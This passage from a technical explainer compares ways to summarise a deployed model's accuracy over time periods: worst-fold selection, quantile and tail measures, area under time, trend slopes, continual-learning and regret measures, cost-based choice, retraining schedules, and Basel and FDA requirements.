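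The theory behind HyperTime has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues assume that one past fold resembles the future test data more than the others do, without knowing which. Let c* be the combination that does best on that fold. If c* has an average loss within the tolerance, then HyperTime's expected loss on the test data is, apart from sampling error, at most

- (1 + κ) × L_avg(c*), if the chosen combination's loss on that fold is no higher than its average loss
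- L_worst(c*), otherwise.

In the second case, choosing by the average alone gives a weaker limit, K × L_worst(c*), because one fold's loss can be up to K times the average.

A developer can't check the condition on c* without knowing which fold resembles the future. If the lowest average error is 10% and c* has an average error of 12%, the tolerance would have to be 20%. The proof also assumes that the fold and the test data come from the same distribution, which is a stronger requirement than resemblance, so it doesn't cover a new kind of shock.

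The Electricity data come close to the favourable case. Models train on one full year and are tested on the next, so each two-month test fold has a counterpart in the training data from the same season. Yet this is the dataset on which the worst-fold criterion didn't improve performance on the worst test fold. Perhaps the hard months weren't seasonal, or one earlier year was too little to learn from.

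HyperTime's folds are also easier to predict than future data. Its cross-validation trains the model on every fold except the one being scored, so when the model predicts an old fold, it has already trained on data from later periods. After deployment, it will have only data from before the period it predicts.

### Which past periods should count?

Three recent studies on choosing models under temporal shift support HyperTime's use of the validation data's dates. They offer only indirect support for putting average performance before worst-fold performance, and none of them compares that order with the reverse.

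The usual split in the TabReD benchmark trains models on older data and validates them on the newest. Cai and Ye found that choosing the validation set at random instead improved performance by 2.17% on average across eleven types of model. This seems to contradict HyperTime, where shuffled folds did worse. The likely explanation is that the usual split keeps the newest data out of training, while a random split includes most of them. HyperTime's cross-validation uses the newest data for training in all but one round, whether or not it shuffles them, so shuffling has no such advantage there.

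Their experiments support this explanation. Removing the time gap between training and test data improved performance by 1.62% with the validation and test sets held fixed. In a separate comparison, making the training-to-validation gap closer in length to the training-to-test gap improved performance by 0.59%.

Random splits raised the standard deviation between training runs by 154% on average, relative to the usual split. Cai and Ye's own split trains on the newest data and validates on the oldest, which is about as far in time from the training data as the test data is. It improved performance by 2.18% and raised the standard deviation by only 17%. This split relies on the data changing about as much going backwards in time as forwards. That may hold for a steady trend, but old data can't show which settings will still work after a sudden change next year.

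*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) combines validation errors from past and current months to estimate the current error more steadily. The researchers tested this on 192 months of apartment sales in Dubai. Each month, they trained ten models on different amounts of past data and picked the one with the lowest estimated error. Their method was most useful when validation data were scarce. They report the average error over all months, so the chosen model could still have had a large error in a few of them.

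Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, asks how much each past fold should count. Each fold trains on a fixed number of consecutive periods and validates on the ones that follow, so it never uses later data to predict earlier data. The score for a combination of settings is a weighted average:

Score(c) = Σ w_k × L_k(c)

The weights w_k add up to 1. Baranovski derives an upper limit on how much worse the chosen combination can be than the best available one. Part of the limit comes from drift and shrinks as weight moves to recent folds. Another part comes from noise and is proportional to √(Σ w_k²), which is smallest when the weights are equal.

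With four folds, this factor is 0.5 for equal weights and 1 when all the weight is on the latest fold. It is 0.61 for weights that halve with each step into the past (8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15), so these weights favour recent data without adding much noise. More data per period also reduces the noise, which makes it safer to rely on fewer folds.

Two applications illustrate the trade-off. In fifty years of American earnings data, the best single predictor of pay changed from sex to education in 1983. Equal weights were slow to reflect this lasting change. Using only the latest fold gave the best results with large samples and the worst with small ones. In sixteen years of flight delays, the best predictor changed with the seasons, so the changes didn't last. Equal weights did best with at least 250 flights a month, because the latest fold reflected a season that was about to end. Weights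 that decayed at a fixed rate were never the worst of the three choices.

HyperTime's worst-fold criterion also puts all the weight on one fold, but the choice of fold depends on the losses. Baranovski's limit doesn't cover this case because it requires weights that don't depend on the data. Noise is still a reason to prefer an average over any single fold when samples are small. After a lasting change, however, the results support using the most recent folds rather than an equal average or an older fold that happened to be the worst. With seasonal data, a developer choosing settings for next January would do better to look at past Januaries, even if the worst past month was a July.

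## Which summary should guide decisions about a deployed model?

Researchers in several fields have proposed measures that lie between the average and the worst-time score, or that also use the order of the periods. Which of the three invented models from earlier is best depends on which of these measures is used. Model A scores 88% in each of eight quarters, B scores 94% except in every fourth quarter, when it scores 74%, and C falls steadily from 96% to 82%.

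### Between the average and the minimum

Models trained for the average can do badly in many settings, and models trained for the worst setting tend to be too cautious, as Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue. They propose judging a model by how it does in most settings, such as most hospitals. With periods as the settings and the error rate as the loss, their measure is:

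Quantile risk at level α = the smallest error rate t such that at least a share α of the periods have an error rate of t or less

At α = 1 this is the error rate of the worst period, and at α = 0.5 it is the median error rate. Bankers call this quantity value at risk. Subtracting it from 100% gives the accuracy the model reaches in at least a fraction α of the periods.

A related measure, conditional value at risk, is the mean of the worst fraction of periods. If m is the number of periods in that fraction:

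Mean of the worst fraction = (1/m) × the sum of the m lowest accuracies

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 88 | 89 | 89 |
| Accuracy reached in at least 75% of quarters | 88 | 94 | 86 |
| Accuracy reached in at least 80% of quarters | 88 | 74 | 84 |
| Mean of the worst 25% of quarters | 88 | 74 | 83 |
| Worst quarter | 88 | 74 | 82 |

The quantile can hide seasonal failures. B is bad in exactly 25% of its quarters, so raising α from 75% to 80% lowers its score by 20 points. An evaluator who chose 75% would rank B first and miss the failures. The mean of the worst 25% avoids this because it includes the size of every failure in the tail.

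The mean of the worst few periods and a low quantile are both steadier than the minimum when there are many periods. If 43 years were equally hard, sampling error would put the worst year about 2.2 standard errors below the true accuracy. The mean of the worst four years would be about 1.7 standard errors below, and the fifth-lowest year, which is the quantile for α = 90%, would be about 1.2 below. This advantage disappears when there are few periods. With fewer than 20, for example, the quantile for α = 95% is the minimum.

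Neither measure depends on the order of the periods. Eastwood and colleagues treat past and future settings as random draws from the same distribution, which is reasonable for new hospitals but not for a trend. If C keeps declining, it will score 80% next quarter, below every score so far. Eastwood and colleagues' training method does allow for risks beyond the largest one observed, because it replaces each observed risk with a small bell curve, which gives the estimated distribution a tail beyond that largest risk. But the length of the tail depends on the width of the curves, not on whether the scores were rising or falling.

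Both measures also depend on where the evaluator cuts the calendar. The method of Li and colleagues, which estimates the average loss in the worst group of a chosen minimum size, can do without such cuts. If the exact date is one of the characteristics that define a group, the worst 5% of cases might all fall in two weeks of March, or on Fridays in December. In terms of accuracy:

Worst-group accuracy at size α = the lowest average accuracy of any group that contains at least a share α of the cases

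When the groups are equal quarters and α is 25%, this gives the same 88, 74 and 83 as the mean of the worst quarters. Li and colleagues also calculate α*, the size above which every group has acceptable performance. If the company requires 85% accuracy, α* is 50% for C and 56% for B, while A meets the requirement for groups of any size. A developer may find α* easier to explain to a customer than a quantile, because it is the share of cases a group must exceed for the promised accuracy to apply.

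### The area under the accuracy curve

Researchers who build malware detectors usually summarise performance over time by the Area Under Time (AUT), which Pendlebury and colleagues introduced in *TESSERACT* (2018). It joins the scores of successive periods with straight lines and measures the area below them. For N periods with scores f_1 to f_N:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1})/2, with k running from 1 to N − 1

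Every period counts twice in this sum except the first and the last, which count once. AUT is therefore an average with half weight for the two end periods, and a little algebra gives:

AUT = average + (average − mean of the first and last scores)/(N − 1)

The AUT is 88.0 for A, 89.7 for B and 89.0 for C. B scores higher than C only because one of its two bad quarters comes last and so gets half weight. If both had fallen in the middle of the test, B's AUT would have been 88.3. The effect is small in a 24-month test, where AUT is nearly the same as the average.

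Reversing the order of the periods does not change AUT, although *TESSERACT* presents it as a measure of robustness to decay over time. AUT is about as steady as the average and can hide a bad month just as easily.

*TESSERACT* applied AUT to three detectors of malicious Android apps, using the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 penalizes both false alarms and missed malware. Over 24 months, the detectors' AUTs were 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64. The first two had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 when the training and test data were split at random. Part of the drop in performance in the last three months came from a shortage of samples, and the paper advises choosing periods long enough to contain a statistically meaningful number of apps.

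F1 is also hard to compare across months, because it depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Its F1 is 0.71 in a month when 10% of apps are malicious and 0.58 in a month when 5% are, even though the detector works equally well in both. *TESSERACT* therefore requires the test data to contain a realistic share of malware, about 10% for Android. If the true share varies from month to month, the month with the worst F1 may just be the one with the least malware.

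AUT is still used, for example in *DRMD* (2025) to evaluate a malware detector trained by reinforcement learning. But Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that the ranking of detectors can depend on the years chosen for the test, a problem they call temporal luck. They trained detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next. The table shows the AUT of four detectors on one of their two datasets.

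| Detector | Test year 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

A researcher who tested only on 2018 would have picked MalScan, which was far behind Drebin in the other three years. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several successive splits. The mean is a clear improvement on a single split, but an unusually good year raises the standard deviation and makes a detector look unstable. Without 2018, MalScan's standard deviation would fall from 0.16 to 0.05, and the detector would look stable with a very low AUT. The four separate AUTs are more informative, and Chow and colleagues require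 them when detectors have similar means.

Even an average over many months can depend on one month with few apps. December 2016 had only 75 apps in this dataset, and leaving it out raised one detector's yearly AUT from 0.46 to 0.49.

A measure that does respond to order is the Theil–Sen slope, which Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, calculate from monthly F1 scores. For every pair of months, they divide the change in the score by the number of months between them, and then take the median of the results:

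Slope = median of (f_j − f_i)/(j − i) over all pairs with i < j

C's slope is −2 points a quarter, and A's and B's are both zero. Because the slope uses a median, a few bad months hardly affect it. This makes it much steadier than a minimum, but it means that the slope doesn't reflect B's bad quarters at all. A lasting shock can also look like a trend. A model that scored 96% for four quarters and 82% for the next four would have a slope of −2.3, slightly steeper than C's, although its accuracy had stopped falling. The slope is best used alongside the average and the worst period, since neither of them measures how accuracy changes over time.

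### Measures for models that keep learning

When a developer updates a model, its accuracy on older kinds of data can drop. In continual learning, researchers usually test a model only after it finishes learning each new task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, instead tested after every training update. They found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply as soon as a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they call the stability gap.

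They propose two measures. For each old task, they find the lowest accuracy at any check since the model learned it, and average these minimums over the old tasks to get min-ACC. With k tasks so far, the worst-case accuracy is:

WC-ACC = (1/k) × accuracy on the current task + (1 − 1/k) × min-ACC

A, B and C never receive updates, so WC-ACC doesn't apply to them directly. But suppose their eight scores came from eight checks on one old task while each model was learning a second task, on which it now scores 90%. WC-ACC would then be 89% for A, 82% for B and 86% for C, regardless of the order of the checks.

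In one experiment, De Lange and colleagues divided 100 types of image into 20 tasks and kept a small store of old examples for the model to train on. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but its WC-ACC was 4.1% and its min-ACC was 0.5%. When they checked accuracy every 1,000 updates instead of every update, WC-ACC rose to 7.1%, because most of the brief drops fell between checks. Lengthening the periods in a test on future data has the same effect.

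WC-ACC can be lower than the model's overall accuracy ever was, because the minimums for different tasks can come from different times. If one old task falls from 80% to 40% while another rises from 40% to 80%, min-ACC is 40%, even though the two tasks average 60% at both checks. WC-ACC is therefore a lower limit on overall accuracy and is no steadier than an ordinary minimum.

*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) uses both measures. It also divides the largest drop in accuracy on a task by the starting accuracy, so a fall from 40% to 20% counts as much as one from 80% to 40%.

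For most companies, the stability gap, a temporary drop in accuracy while a model is learning, matters only if customers use the model during that time. A company that trains the new version separately and switches over when it is ready doesn't expose customers to the drop, so it should care about the finished version's accuracy.

Online learning studies algorithms that make a prediction, receive the answer and adjust. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Regret over a long run can be low even if the algorithm does very badly for part of it. In an example from *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010), an algorithm has zero regret over T rounds, but over the final half it loses T/2 more than a fixed choice would have. Online learning also offers a measure based on the worst stretch of time.

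Hazan and Seshadhri introduced adaptive regret in 2007 to deal with this, according to *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2019). It is the largest regret over any unbroken interval from round r to round s:

Adaptive regret = max over all intervals [r, s] of (the algorithm's total loss in [r, s] − the lowest total loss of any fixed choice in [r, s])

We can apply it to A, B and C by treating the three models as the fixed choices and adding up their error rates in percentage points. The table also gives a simpler measure, the lowest average accuracy over two consecutive quarters.

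| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average accuracy over two consecutive quarters | 88 | 84 | 83 |
| Adaptive regret over intervals of any length (lower is better) | 22 | 16 | 24 |
| Adaptive regret over single quarters only (lower is better) | 8 | 16 | 10 |

B has the lowest adaptive regret when intervals can have any length, because its failures are short and the others trail it for several quarters in a row, but it has the highest over single quarters. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) criticises the original measure for handling short intervals poorly. A standard guarantee for it limits regret over T rounds to roughly √(T log³ T). With 10,000 rounds and at most one error per round, that is about 2,800 errors, apart from a constant factor, while an interval of 100 rounds can contain at most 100. Daniely and colleagues addressed this in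 *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) with algorithms that perform close to the best possible on every interval and have regret limits that depend on the interval's length.

The lowest average over two consecutive quarters depends on the order of the quarters. So does adaptive regret when it covers intervals of any length, rather than only single quarters. If B's two bad quarters were next to each other, its lowest two-quarter average would fall from 84% to 74%, while its overall average and minimum would stay the same. The lowest two-quarter average is also steadier than the single-quarter minimum because it averages over a longer period.

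Adaptive regret, like Iovine and colleagues' adaptation score, is a relative measure, so a model can do well on it in a hard period while getting most of its predictions wrong. It is therefore more useful for judging how quickly an algorithm adapts than for deciding whether customers can rely on its predictions.

### Choosing by the cost of errors

The choice between these measures depends on what errors cost. Suppose the company handles 10,000 cases a quarter and each error costs $20 to fix. Over two years, A makes 9,600 errors and B makes 8,800. If the costs of errors add up, average accuracy is the right summary and the company should choose B, which saves $16,000.

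Now suppose staff can correct at most 2,000 errors a quarter, and any further errors reach customers. The company must not use a model that is less than 80% accurate. B fails this requirement in its two bad quarters, when it makes 2,600 errors each, while A never makes more than 1,200 in a quarter. The company should therefore choose by worst-period accuracy, which favors A.

Many real cases fall between these two rules. If the company could deploy B but had to pay a penalty for each quarter below 80%, B's saving of $16,000 would cover two penalties of up to $8,000 each. With larger penalties, A would be cheaper. A developer who can estimate the cost of a bad period doesn't need to treat the minimum as an absolute rule.

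In this example, staff can correct a fixed number of errors, so the accuracy the model needs depends on the number of cases. If the company had 20,000 cases in a quarter, staff could still correct only 2,000 errors, and the model would need to be at least 90% accurate. Model A, at 88%, would make 2,400 errors and fail. An evaluator who applies the same minimum accuracy to every period can miss a busy period in which the model is slightly more accurate but causes more harm because it makes more errors.

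The worst-period rule can also pass a model that is about to fail. C's lowest score is 82%, so it meets the 80% limit, but if its decline continues, it will fall below that limit within two quarters.

The company could also do better by switching models during the year. If B's fourth-quarter failures recur every year, it could use B for the first three quarters and A for the fourth. This would result in 6,000 errors over two years, well below either model's total, and accuracy would never fall below 88%. Finding this option requires the accuracy of every quarter, not just the average and worst-time scores. However, two bad fourth quarters are only modest evidence that a third will follow.

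Herzog and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about malware detectors, which they score on several measures of accuracy, confidence and workload. They advise choosing the measure based on which failure would do the most harm in a given deployment, and suggest looking at the slope when the detector is rarely retrained.

### When the model is retrained

If the company retrains its model every quarter, only the periods before the next update matter, plus any delay in getting the correct labels. Suppose retraining always returns C to 96%, after which it again loses 2 points a quarter. Its average accuracy in use would be 96% with quarterly retraining, 95% with half-yearly retraining and 93% with yearly retraining. C would then have a higher average than both A and B, and also a higher minimum, since it never falls below 90% even with yearly retraining.

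How often to retrain is itself a question of cost. Let R be the cost of retraining once, N the number of cases per period, c the cost of an error and s the share of accuracy lost per period. If the decline is steady and retraining fully reverses it, the cheapest number of periods between updates is about:

m = √(2R/(N × c × s))

With R = $8,000, N = 10,000, c = $20 and s = 0.02, m is 2, so the company should retrain every two quarters. It should judge the model by its accuracy in the first two quarters after training, and repeat the test from several start dates to see whether that accuracy is consistent. This test measures accuracy under the actual retraining schedule, whereas a stability horizon estimates how long one version stays acceptable.

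However, retraining may not fully restore accuracy. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of *TESSERACT*, found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time, although it supports limiting a comparison to a window such as the next three months. Herzog and colleagues updated ten malware detectors every month with up to 400 newly labelled apps. All ten detectors' F1 scores trended downward over the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. The decline was mild on one of the other datasets and absent on two, so it may depend largely on the particular apps. A developer should still compare accuracy across successive versions, because testing each version on only the next few months of data would miss a slow decline from one version to the next.

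### What regulators ask for

Banking rules consider both long-run averages and bad periods. Under the Basel framework, published by the Bank for International Settlements, some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These models estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year and the share of the loan that the bank would then lose.

The rules require banks to estimate the probability of default as a long-run average of yearly default rates, using at least five years of data with a representative mix of good and bad years. The estimate of the loss after a default must reflect an economic downturn where that matters, and it can't be lower than the long-run average loss. The reasoning is similar to choosing a summary by cost. A bank can absorb variation in defaults over many years, but it also needs enough capital when many borrowers default at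 once and the collateral is worth less.

The long-run average of losses gives every default the same weight, so years with many defaults count for more. Suppose 10 borrowers default in each of four good years, with a loss of 30% per loan, and 60 default in a bad year, with a loss of 50%. Weighting each year equally gives an average loss of 34%, while weighting each default equally gives 42%. Wild-Time weights every period equally, which here would understate the bank's average loss per default.

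Banks must also test their capital against a recession, but a mild one, such as two consecutive quarters of zero growth, is enough. The framework states that the aim isn't to consider the worst case, so the test is closer to a quantile than to a minimum.

Banks compare actual default rates with their estimates for each class of borrower at least once a year, and must be able to show that the actual rates fall within the expected range. They set their own standards for when a deviation is large enough to call the model into question, and those standards must allow for the business cycle. If actual losses stay above the estimates, the bank has to raise the estimates. These rules set no minimum accuracy for a model in any single year.

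The framework has one strict yearly test, but for losses rather than accuracy. Some countries may treat loans secured on certain commercial buildings more favourably if, each year, total losses on such lending stay within 0.5% of outstanding loans and losses on the best-secured part stay within 0.3%. A single year above either limit ends the favourable treatment, even if average losses are low.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked how to measure the performance of deployed AI-enabled medical devices, but hasn't settled on a measure. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers mostly evaluate these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency asked which performance measures developers and hospitals use, over what timeframe, what triggers a closer assessment, and how they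 define and respond to a decline. The request, open for comments until 1 December 2025, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. It sets no minimum accuracy, either per period or on average.

A developer therefore can't take a ready-made minimum accuracy for each period from either document. The Basel rules are still a useful example of how to set one, because they require each bank to write down in advance how large a deviation would cast doubt on its model.

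### What to report

Readers of an evaluation will have different costs and different retraining schedules, so no single summary will suit them all. A report should give them enough to calculate the one they need:

- **The accuracy of every period, in date order.** From this list, a reader can calculate the average, the minimum, a quantile, the slope and the worst run of consecutive periods.
- **The number of examples in each period and an interval for each score.** Suppose the company checks 500 of B's predictions each quarter. After allowing for the choice of the worst of eight quarters, the 95% interval for a score of 74% runs from about 69% to 79%, entirely below the 80% floor. With 200 predictions, it would run from about 66% to 82%, and the company couldn't be sure that B had broken the limit.
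- **The date of the worst period.** B's two lowest scores both fall in a fourth quarter, which suggests a seasonal problem and a possible remedy. C's lowest is its latest, which is a reason to retrain soon.
- **The length of a period and the kind of date used.** Chow and colleagues found that the dates on which apps first reached VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, matched their release dates on Google Play poorly. Sorting by the wrong date can move examples into different periods and so change which one is worst.
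- **The retraining schedule.** This includes the last date in the training data, the time between updates and the delay before correct labels arrive. With these, a reader can tell which of the listed periods the model would actually have served before its next update.
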